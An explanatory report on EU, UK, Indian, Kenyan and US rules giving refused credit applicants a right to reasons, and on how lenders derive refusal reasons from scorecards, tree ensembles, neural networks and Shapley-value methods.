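The words "actually applied" could create problems for lenders that rely on post hoc approximations to explain their decisions. If an approximation identifies the wrong factor, the lender has described a procedure it did not use. The court did not say how close the approximation must be.

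The court also gave applicants no practical way to test an explanation themselves. It did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, and it noted that the right to check one's own data comes from a different part of Article 15. The court did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the actual profile and why that profile differed from the result it gave CK. Applicants who suspect that an explanation is false will usually have to complain to the data protection authority or sue.

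A company can still object that some of the information is a trade secret or contains other people's data. It must then give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

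### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't help an applicant whose score fell in the middle band if an employee refused the application after a real review. The rights in the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) apply whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many pay-later offers, but not mortgages or business loans.

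Under Article 18(8), the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention. The directive defines this as a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The preamble, which Bauer and colleagues quote, adds "the main variables" to this list. The consumer can also express a point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Human intervention in the directive's sense can end with an explanation, so a consumer who wants a person to reconsider a refusal needs to ask for a review, which may still not lead to a loan.

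The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan.

Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass national laws and must apply them from 20 November 2026, so these rights are about two weeks old. A directive binds private lenders through national law, so if a country is late or has implemented it incorrectly, an applicant generally can't sue a private lender on the directive alone. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Two people refused by the same online lender in different countries might therefore have different rights for a while.

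### Credit models under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except for systems meant to detect financial fraud. Rules that people write by hand, such as an automatic refusal for a recent bankruptcy, generally fall outside the act's definition of AI. A refusal under such a rule can still be an automated decision under the GDPR.

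Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements concern developers and the lenders that use their systems, and cover matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Under Article 86, a person subject to a lender's decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

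The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date and postponed them for credit models until 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advised companies to keep preparing and to study the European Commission's draft guidance on which systems are high-risk.

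It is less clear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 today. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Its original start date of 2 August 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, therefore seems to stand. But the provision that makes credit models high-risk is in the postponed Section 1, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed that article too.

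Lenders may also be able to argue that their older models are exempt. As amended, Article 111 applies the AI Act to high-risk systems already in use before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this limit also applies to the right to an explanation in Article 86. A lender could then launch a model in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without owing anyone an explanation under the act. Lenders retrain their models from time to time, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant design change.

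Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers the subject. The wording does not go that far, since "to the extent" leaves Article 86 available where the directive has gaps. For example, a sole trader who borrows for a business is not a consumer under the directive. If an employee took a real part in the refusal, the trader could not rely on Article 22 of the GDPR either, and Article 86 might provide the only right to an explanation. Bauer and colleagues similarly suggest reading Article 86 as a residual safeguard.

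The Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would change Article 22 so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The bank with the week-long car loan process would then have a much easier case. Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council was heading into negotiations on the final text. Article 22 keeps its present wording until those negotiations produce a new law.

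### Explanation or justification

All three EU laws leave open how much a lender has to explain. Górski points out that the "logic" of a system could mean anything from the fact that the lender used AI to the formulas that turned the data into a score. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only the overall weights that a model gives its factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. These rulings came before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and are hard to reconcile with it, because overall weights may not explain an individual result. In Górski's example, income generally carries half the weight in a model, but credit history decides a particular case.

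Górski wants lenders to go beyond technical accounts and give a legal justification. A judge must set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but needn't describe the brain activity behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply report that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should likewise state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argue from them to the refusal. Górski finds support in the directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic.

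A justification would help most when the lender used questionable data. Suppose an applicant lost 15 points for a postal code. The lender could give a technical explanation by reporting the deduction, but to justify it, the lender would have to show why a postal code is relevant and proportionate information about someone's financial circumstances. The applicant could then dispute that reasoning.

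It would add less to an ordinary refusal. Private lenders are mostly free to turn people down, so the legal part of the letter might state only that the lender had to assess creditworthiness and found it too low. Górski's evidence that technical explanations fail also comes largely from research with lawyers, who struggled with software-highlighted text and with explanations of tax cases. Refused borrowers might react differently to a sentence about late payments.

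More seriously, a persuasive justification can be false. Górski suggests that language models could draft these letters, but acknowledges that the models sometimes present false information as fact. A lender could send a well-argued letter about late payments when the score was based mainly on something else. Such a letter would not satisfy the CJEU, because it would not explain the procedure the lender actually applied. A justification is therefore useful alongside an accurate account of the score, but can't replace it.

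Lenders worry about disclosing too much. Bauer and colleagues expect that whatever a lender tells one customer will not stay confidential for long, and that this may make lenders less willing to use very opaque models. Competitors could collect many individual explanations and work out parts of the model. Applicants could also game the model by changing what it measures without becoming more likely to repay. For example, someone who changes how they use their phone because a lender scores phone data probably has not become a better risk, whereas someone who starts paying bills on time to raise a score probably has.

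The duty to explain only partly conflicts with trade secrecy. Companies most want to protect the formula, and the CJEU has said that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation anyway. But an outsider may need the formula to check whether a simple explanation is true. Under the CJEU's procedure, an authority or court can examine it in confidence. Bauer and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce reports explaining the scores. This could spare applicants a lawsuit, as long as the intermediary could inspect the model rather than rely on the company's description of it.

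### The United Kingdom, India and Kenya

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless it uses sensitive data. It must still tell applicants about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reported that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer lending, had reviewed the use of AI in retail finance after members of parliament criticised regulators. The review gives refused applicants no new rights unless the regulator follows it with rules.

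India's central bank issued its current digital lending directions in May 2025. They mainly protect people who get a loan, for example by requiring a standard statement of its costs, consent for data collection and a way to complain. The central bank's older fair practices code does more for refused applicants, because it directs banks to give them the main reasons in writing. Neither creates a specific right to have a person reconsider an automated refusal, and India's 2023 data protection act has no equivalent of Article 22. This makes it easier for a lender such as TrustPaisa to remove manual verification entirely.

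Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is closer to the EU model. It restricts solely automated decisions that have significant effects, with similar exceptions. A lender that makes such a decision must notify the applicant in writing, and the applicant can ask the lender to reconsider or to make a new decision that isn't fully automated. The central bank's 2022 regulations for digital credit providers deal mostly with licensing, clear loan terms and abusive debt collection.

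The table sets these rules beside the US duty to give reasons.

| Law | Trigger | What the applicant must be told | Right to a human | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, if the lender relies on contract or consent; otherwise as the authorising law provides | May 2018 |
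| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | On request, the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | Yes, including a review of the decision | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation only | 2 August 2026, but its use before 2 December 2027 is disputable |
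| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes | February 2026 |
| India: fair practices code for banks | Rejection of a loan application | Main reasons, in writing | No specific right | 2003, extended to loans of all sizes in 2007 |
| Kenya: Data Protection Act | Solely automated decision with legal or significant effects | That the decision was automated | Yes, reconsideration or a new decision | November 2019 |
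| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Adverse action, automated or not | Principal reasons, or the right to obtain them | No | Right to reasons added in 1976 |

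## Why some scoring models are harder to read than others

To give reasons that satisfy these laws, a lender has to work out how its model produced a particular score. This is easy with a scorecard, but scorecards miss patterns in which the effect of one input depends on the values of others. Models that capture those patterns are harder to read.

In a constructed example, a lender has records of 4,000 past borrowers, 1,000 in each of four groups.

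| Credit history and card use | Actual default rate | Logistic regression predicts | Decision tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, light use | 4% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Long history, heavy use | 4% | 5.4% | 4% |
| Short history, light use | 8% | 9.4% | 8% |
| Short history, heavy use | 20% | 18.6% | 20% |

Among people with a short history, heavy card users defaulted two and a half times as often as light users, but card use made no difference among people with a long history. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another in this way.

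### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard, has this formula:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ

Here *p* is the probability of default, each *x* is an input and each β is a weight. The left side is the log-odds of default, which is the log-odds of repayment with the sign reversed. The software chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. For the 4,000 borrowers, the result is:

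log-odds of default = −3.638 + 1.377 × short + 0.782 × heavy

"Short" is 1 for a short history and 0 for a long one, and "heavy" is 1 for heavy card use and 0 otherwise. The lender converts the log-odds *z* into a probability using *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weight of 0.782 applies to every heavy user and lowers their scores by about 23 points on the scale used earlier. That is too much for people with a long history and too little for people with a short one. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 5%. It would refuse heavy users with a long history, whose actual default rate is 4%, and cite their card use. That reason would accurately describe the model's decision, because light users with the same history have an estimated risk of 2.6% and would be accepted. But the refusal would still be a mistake, even though the model is readable, because card use makes no difference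 to risk in that group.

A developer who suspects the interaction can add a term for it:

log-odds of default = −3.178 + 0.736 × short + 1.056 × short × heavy

This reproduces all four default rates and is still easy to read. Knowing which terms to add is difficult, because 40 inputs form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Developers can also build separate scorecards for different segments of applicants. They usually do this by hand and in limited time, and FinRegLab notes that most segmented models have fewer than a dozen segments.

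### A single decision tree

A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no tests. To choose each test, the fitting algorithm tries every input and threshold and keeps the split that best separates defaulters from repayers. A common measure of how mixed a group is is Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group that defaulted. It is zero when everyone in the group had the same outcome.

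In the example, 9% of all borrowers defaulted, so the impurity is 0.164. Splitting them by credit history gives groups with default rates of 4% and 14% and an average impurity of 0.159. Splitting them by card use gives 6% and 12%, with an average of 0.162. The algorithm therefore splits by history first and then repeats the search within each branch. Card use splits borrowers with short histories into groups with default rates of 8% and 20%, but it makes no difference to the default rate of those with long histories, so that branch ends. The algorithm finds this interaction without anyone having to suspect it in advance. An applicant's probability of default is the default rate of the past borrowers in the same final group.

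When a decision tree splits applicants by length of credit history and then by card use, the lender can explain a refusal by following the applicant's path, here a short history and then heavy card use. But the lender can't give card use a fixed number of points, as it could in a scorecard, because heavy use adds 12 percentage points of risk on one branch and none on the other.

A single tree's predictions also jump at each threshold, and it needs many branches to represent a dozen small effects that add up. The algorithm that builds the tree never revises an early split, so a slightly different sample of borrowers can produce a very different tree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that such step-by-step methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Algorithms that search for the best small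 set of rules avoid these extra conditions, but the search is computationally hard.

### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest reduces the instability by averaging. The software fits hundreds of trees, each to a random sample of borrowers, and considers only a random selection of inputs at each split. The forest's probability of default is the average of the trees' probabilities, which smooths out the jumps and many quirks of individual samples. But an applicant now follows hundreds of paths instead of one, and card use may come first on some, last on others and not at all on the rest. Anyone can read each path, but no single path produces the averaged probability.

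The trees in a forest are independent, so if they all underestimate the same group, averaging preserves the mistake. Gradient boosting builds the trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors that remain:

*F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + ν*h*ₘ(*x*)

*F* is the running estimate of the log-odds of default, *h*ₘ is the newest tree, and ν is a small number, such as 0.1, that limits each tree's influence. After the last tree, the lender converts *F* into a probability, as in logistic regression.

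In the example, every borrower starts at the overall default rate of 9%. A borrower's error is *y* − *p*, where *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The average error is +0.11 for heavy users with a short history and −0.05 for people with a long one. In XGBoost, a popular version of boosting, each final group of a tree adds its average error divided by *p*(1 − *p*), apart from some penalties. With ν at 0.1, the first tree raises the estimate for the first group to 10.2% and lowers the estimate for the second to 8.5%. Later trees move the two estimates towards 20% and 4%.

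A finished boosted-tree model can contain thousands of trees. According to FinRegLab, boosted trees tend to make fewer prediction errors than other tree-based models. But the effect of card use is spread across thousands of small adjustments, and a tree six levels deep can make each adjustment depend on up to six inputs. There is then no single answer to how much card use lowered a score, because it depends on which other inputs the lender holds fixed. Shapley values are one way to choose an answer.

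### Neural networks

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer produces the probability of default. To fit the network, the software starts with random weights, works out which small changes would reduce the prediction error, makes them and repeats this many times.

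A single unit can represent the interaction in the example by computing max(0, short + heavy − 1), which equals 1 only if the history is short and the card use is heavy. With continuous inputs, such units can make the combined effect change gradually, whereas trees change it in steps. Networks can also process text or long sequences of transactions. FinRegLab reports that lenders use networks extensively to detect fraud and that some use them for underwriting.

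The unit in the example is easy to name because its weights were chosen by hand. Training doesn't name the units, and a unit in a real network may combine all the inputs and pass the result to other units, which combine it with other results. A small network with 40 inputs and layers of 64 and 32 units has 4,737 weights. All of them can be inspected, but few correspond to anything a lender could put in a notice.

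### Other sources of opacity

Rudin uses "black box" for two kinds of model: those too complicated for anyone to understand and those that a company keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is secret. But judging by its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company disclosed it. A credit bureau's scorecard is also secret, and people could understand it if the bureau disclosed it. A model made of 3,000 decision trees would still be too complicated to understand after disclosure.

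The inputs can also be opaque. If another model estimated the applicant's income, "low estimated income" does not explain why that model's estimate was low. Inputs can overlap, too. A boosted model might use both total card use and the highest use on any one card, in different branches. Each may then rank low as a reason, even though card use as a whole decided the case.

### Keeping flexible models readable

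Lenders can restrict a flexible model so that it stays closer to a scorecard. One common restriction is a monotonic constraint, which allows the estimated risk to move in only one direction as an input rises and everything else stays the same. More late payments, for instance, can never lower the estimated risk. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how the boosting programs XGBoost and LightGBM enforce this by rejecting splits that break the rule and limiting the values at the ends of branches. CatBoost instead adjusts those values after every round. Koklev found that the constraints reduced AUC by between almost nothing and about 2.9%.

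A monotonic constraint prevents absurd reasons for refusing someone, such as having too few late payments. It also rules out real patterns that change direction. FinRegLab gives the example that people with average card use may be safer than both those near their limits and those who almost never use their cards. The constraint does not remove interactions either. In the tree example, more card use never lowers the risk, so the tree already satisfies the constraint, but the effect of card use still depends on credit history.

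Developers can control interactions by limiting the depth of the trees or specifying which inputs may appear together. If each boosted tree has only one split, the model is a sum of separate effects and cannot capture any interactions, including the one in the example. A developer could allow only history and card use to interact, but the model would then miss any other interaction.

Generalised additive models work on the same principle. They replace each weight in logistic regression with a curve:

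ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

The lender can plot every curve and read an applicant's contribution from it, much like points on a scorecard. A plain additive model makes the same error in the example as logistic regression, because its curve for card use cannot depend on history. Explainable boosting machines, which researchers at Microsoft developed, fit the curves with many tiny trees, one input at a time, and then add terms for the pairs of inputs that improve the predictions most. One such term would recover all four default rates. The model still leaves out interactions among three or more inputs and those between any pairs not selected. With 40 inputs and ten pairs, it has 50 charts, and the lender needs either a reason code for "heavy card use combined with a short history" or a rule for dividing the effect between the two.

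Using fewer inputs helps with any model. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation for loan default that multiplied 42 inputs, each raised to its own power. It hid nothing, but hardly anyone could have followed it. They cut it down in stages:

- Pruning drops the weakest inputs.
- A directional rule also drops the strength of each remaining effect.
- A scorecard keeps approximate strengths as whole points, but reduces each input to a yes-or-no condition.
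- A tally merely counts the conditions that the applicant meets.

In an illustration by Lumadjeng and colleagues, high card use earns five risk points, short employment three and low age one. The scorecard flags anyone with at least six points, and the tally flags anyone who meets at least two conditions. A young applicant with a new job and moderate card use has four points but meets two conditions, so only the tally flags them. Across four financial data sets, the researchers found that pruning barely reduced predictive accuracy, but that simpler rules could predict well and still rank people differently from the original equation. A lender that scores with the full equation but takes its reasons from the simple rule could therefore give reasons for a decision its model didn't make. It can avoid this by using the simple rule for the decision too.

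### Foundation models and language models

All the models described so far learn from the lender's own records during fitting. Tabular foundation models do most of their learning earlier. Their developers train a neural network on a huge number of data tables, most of them artificial, until it can predict missing outcomes in a table it has not seen before. A lender then supplies records of its past borrowers and their outcomes, along with a new applicant's details, and the network returns a probability of default without further fitting.

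In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets. TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, had the highest average AUC, but it underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. This matters little for ranking applicants, but a lender that approves only applicants with a predicted default risk below 5% would approve riskier people than it intended unless it corrected the probabilities.

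Such a score depends on the network's weights and on the table of past borrowers the lender supplied. If the lender replaces old borrowers with recent ones, an applicant's score and reasons may change without any retraining. If the table contains few heavy users with short histories, the prediction for that group may depend more on the artificial tables used in training than on any real borrower. Baesens and colleagues treat it as an open question whether explanations of these models mainly reflect the lender's own data or relationships learned in the earlier training.

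A general-purpose language model can score an applicant without a table of past borrowers. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models descriptions of loans from the US platform LendingClub. They asked the models for the probability of repayment and a short explanation, and separately asked whether each input would help or hurt an application. For 250 loans, they also estimated each input's actual influence by changing the inputs and rescoring each loan about 440 times. The models' own accounts often did not match these estimates.

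This finding is a warning against sending applicants whatever reasons a language model writes about its own score. It is weaker evidence that the reasons were false, because the estimates were approximations and a general statement about an input need not hold for every loan. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much stronger current models. In April 2026 FinRegLab reported that banks do not widely use generative AI for underwriting, because they are concerned that they can't manage the risks effectively.

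### Should regulators insist on simple models?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One reason is that a separate explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Even an explanation that always predicts the model's decision can name the wrong cause, such as a postal code when the model used only income and debts that vary by postal code.

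No simple substitute can fully describe a complex model, but a lender can still make true statements about one applicant. For example, it can change one input, run the model again and report truthfully that the applicant would have passed with that change. Rudin considers such counterfactual explanations insufficient, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person.

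Rudin also makes an empirical argument that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful, structured inputs, as credit files largely do. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while understanding the results and improving the data brought larger gains. Rudin, who had also worked on financial risk, had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. That experience is relevant to lending but does not measure how much simple and complex models differ in performance there.

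Rudin suggests banning a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, which would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version of the ban, in which the company must prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. These proposals depend on companies having the skill and time to build good interpretable models, and on flawed decisions costing more than that work. The outcome under the stricter version would also depend on who has the burden of proof, because it is very hard to prove that no such model exists.

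Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, consider a lender and a regulator with different goals. The lender wants the most accurate score, while the regulator may also want smaller gaps between racial groups or better predictions in a recession. The regulator can understand only a simple description of the score, which in the paper is a linear regression of the score on a few variables. It can limit the lender to models that simple, or it can allow any model whose description has the weights the regulator wants. In the second case, the lender matches those weights but chooses the rest of the model to suit its own goals.

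Let *L* be the lender's ideal score and *R* the regulator's. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better by allowing complex models if and only if:

error in describing (*L* − *R*) < error in describing *R*

"Error" means the average squared difference that remains after the best linear description. The disagreement must be easier to describe than the ideal score.

In the four-group example, suppose the regulator wants to count heavy users with short histories as less risky than their 20% default rate, but its description of the model includes only the length of the history. Allowing the complex model is better if the regulator wants a reduction of less than 6 percentage points, and the history-only model is better if it wants a larger one. If the description also included a flag for "short history and heavy use", the regulator could adjust that group's score directly, whatever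 the size of the reduction. This is the argument for "targeted" explanations, which use the variables that best capture the disagreement instead of those that best summarise the score.

One study compared complex and simple scoring models on about 300,000 US credit files that showed a new credit card. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 inputs, and the simple ones were linear regressions with five. A lower squared error means more accurate predictions of repayment.

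| Model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants, in percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

Both restricted complex models beat both simple ones on accuracy and on the approval gap. The results of the recession test are less clear. Blattner and colleagues conclude that lenders and regulators both gain from the complex models there too. But if the lender weights good and bad times as they assume, its error is higher with the targeted explanation (0.131) than with its own choice of simple model (0.123). It then gains from the complex model only if the alternative is a simple model that the regulator designs.

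The proof assumes that the lender and the regulator both judge a score by squared error, and that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and knows where their interests diverge. In the abstract of a 2024 revision, Blattner and colleagues add the conditions that the disagreement is limited and that complex models perform sufficiently better than simple ones.

Rudin would ban a complex model only if an interpretable one were as good, and the five-input regression that Blattner and colleagues used is a weak stand-in for the best interpretable model. An additive model with a few dozen inputs and some interactions between pairs of them might have closed much of the gap, but they did not test one. Their result is a good argument against forcing lenders to use very crude models, but it does little to weaken Rudin's milder proposals.

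Unclear rules could push lenders towards crude models even if complex ones are not banned. *Policy Letter 114* from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, warns that lenders facing unpredictable disclosure duties may simplify their models and narrow their lending criteria, which can lead to mispriced loans and exclude some borrowers. The harm depends on how much accuracy the simpler models lose.

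The two sides also have different readers in mind. Blattner and colleagues study explanations given to a regulator that wants to control how a model treats whole groups. A lender would still have to give a refused applicant the reasons for their own score, which a five-variable summary of all scores can't provide.

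## How a model's refusal is turned into reasons

A lender that scores applicants with boosted trees or a neural network has no table of points from which to read the reasons for a refusal, so it has to calculate them. FinRegLab's 2026 framework describes how large US banks do this. While building the model, developers choose an explanation method and a reference profile, which is the applicant or group with which they will compare each refused applicant. They also assign the model's inputs to reason codes, then generate trial notices for past applicants and review them with compliance or legal staff.

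Once the model is in use, software repeats the calculation for every refusal. It divides the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score among the inputs, adds up the shares that belong to the same reason code, ranks the codes and puts the top four or five in the notice. How these steps are set up can change what the applicant reads.

### Why lenders stopped explaining a simpler model

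Some lenders at first took the reasons for a refusal from a second model, a linear regression fitted to the machine-learning model's predictions. FinRegLab now rejects this method, because a second model can't accurately measure how much each input mattered in the original.

The four groups of borrowers in the previous section show why. A logistic regression fitted to the decision tree's predictions adds 0.782 to the log-odds of default for heavy card use, whatever the applicant's history, but the tree itself adds nothing for heavy card use when the applicant has a long history. Suppose the lender adds late payments to the tree and refuses a heavy card user with a long history because of them. The reasons taken from the regression could include card use, although the applicant would have got the same score without it.

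LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the credit model with a simpler one that covers only applicants similar to the one refused. The software makes up many such applicants, scores them with the real model and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the applicants closest to the refused one. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

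*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues that refused and approved applicants may be too far apart for a local model, such as the one LIME uses, to fit well. Suppose a credit model applies a fixed penalty to anyone who uses more than half of their card limits. An applicant who uses 90% gets the same penalty as all of their close neighbours, so LIME gives card use no weight, even if the penalty was the only reason for the refusal.

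The made-up neighbours can also describe impossible people, such as someone whose accounts are older on average than their oldest account. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, modified LIME to account for such links between inputs. Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020), in *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, chose Shapley values instead for a model that the small-business lender QuickBooks Capital began using in July 2019, saying that these values agree better with human intuition. That is a weak argument for using them in notices, since a reason can be intuitive without being true of the model.

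### Dividing up the score difference

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the gains from a cooperative game among the players. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, use a version called baseline Shapley. The players are the model's inputs, and the gain is the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference profile. Starting from the reference profile, the software switches one input at a time to the applicant's value and records how much the log-odds change. The order of the switches matters only if the model has interactions between inputs, in which case the software averages the changes over all possible orders.

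Suppose the lender with the decision tree refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. A refused applicant has a short history, heavy card use and a 20% risk. The reference profile has a long history, light card use and a 4% risk. The log-odds of default are −1.386 for the applicant and −3.178 for the reference profile, a difference of 1.792.

| Order of switching | Due to short history | Due to heavy card use |
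|---|---|---|
| History first | 0.736 | 1.056 |
| Card use first | 1.792 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.264 | 0.528 |

For a model with *K* inputs, the share of input *k* is:

*E*ₖ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *k*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *f*(*S*) is the log-odds of a mixed profile with the applicant's values for the inputs in *S* and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *k*. The shares always add up to the full difference.

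Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, using a neural network with ten inputs. They set the cut-off at a 25% default risk and used a reference profile with a risk of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%. The age of their credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference in log-odds, and three credit inquiries in the past 12 months accounted for 31.2%. Four card inquiries in the past 24 months accounted for only 5.7%. The researchers suspected that this small share might be an artefact, because the two inquiry counts are highly correlated.

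Another problem is that switching related inputs one at a time can create impossible profiles. Suppose an applicant owes $16,000 on a card with a $30,000 limit, and the software switches only the limit, to a reference value of $10,000. The mixed profile now shows a balance above the limit, but its recorded card use is still 53%. The model was never trained on such a profile, so its score may mean little. Nair and colleagues therefore suggest switching closely related inputs together. When they did this for the same applicant, inquiries as a whole accounted for 36.2% of the difference.

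### Getting the answer fast enough

The formula needs a score for every mixture of the two profiles, or 2ᴷ scores for K inputs. That is 1,024 for ten inputs, about a million for 20 and more than a trillion for 40. Nair and colleagues consider about 20 inputs manageable.

US law gives the lender 30 days to send a notice, so the reasons don't have to be ready when the refusal appears on the screen. But a lender that wants to show them immediately has only seconds to produce them, and one that sends them later still has to keep up with the volume. Suppose a lender refuses 300,000 people a day, compares each of them with 50 reference applicants and sorts the model's inputs into six groups. Each comparison takes 64 scores, so the lender has to calculate 960 million scores a day to explain its refusals.

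Lenders that use boosted trees can avoid most of this work with an algorithm called Tree SHAP. Each path through a tree tests only a few inputs, and the algorithm ignores the rest. In the version that uses explicit reference applicants, it sends the refused applicant and a reference applicant down each tree together. When the two would take different branches, it follows both and records which input separated them. At the end of each path, a formula turns these records into shares. A boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, so the software can add up the shares from each tree in the same way, and the result is exact. A model with 1,000 trees, each six levels deep, has at most 64,000 path ends.

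According to FinRegLab, lenders frequently use this version for boosted trees because research suggests it is more accurate than the faster default. For neural networks, they tend to use integrated gradients, which moves in small steps along a straight line from the reference profile to the applicant and adds up each input's effect across those steps.

### A different reference profile, different reasons

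With a cut-off of 10%, the lender in the decision-tree example would approve three of the four groups. Any of those three could serve as the reference profile for the refused applicant.

| Reference profile | Estimated risk | Due to short history | Due to heavy card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, light card use | 4% | 1.264 | 0.528 |
| Long history, heavy card use | 4% | 1.792 | 0 |
| Short history, light card use | 8% | 0 | 1.056 |

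Credit history is the main reason in the first two comparisons and plays no part in the last one, although the applicant, the model and the score are the same.

FinRegLab reports that many lenders use approved applicants as the reference group, which requires overriding software that by default draws a random sample from the data used to develop the model. Some lenders use everyone who applied, and others use the highest score the model can give, so they don't have to change the reference whenever they move the cut-off. Nair and colleagues use the 75th percentile of each input and note that their method works with any reference point. The calculation does work with any of them, but a lender still has to decide which list of reasons to send.

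*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the cut-off. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants learn more from seeing where they fell short of the standard than from a comparison with an ideal customer. One of the two example methods in the official comments on Regulation B also compares the refused applicant with applicants who just passed.

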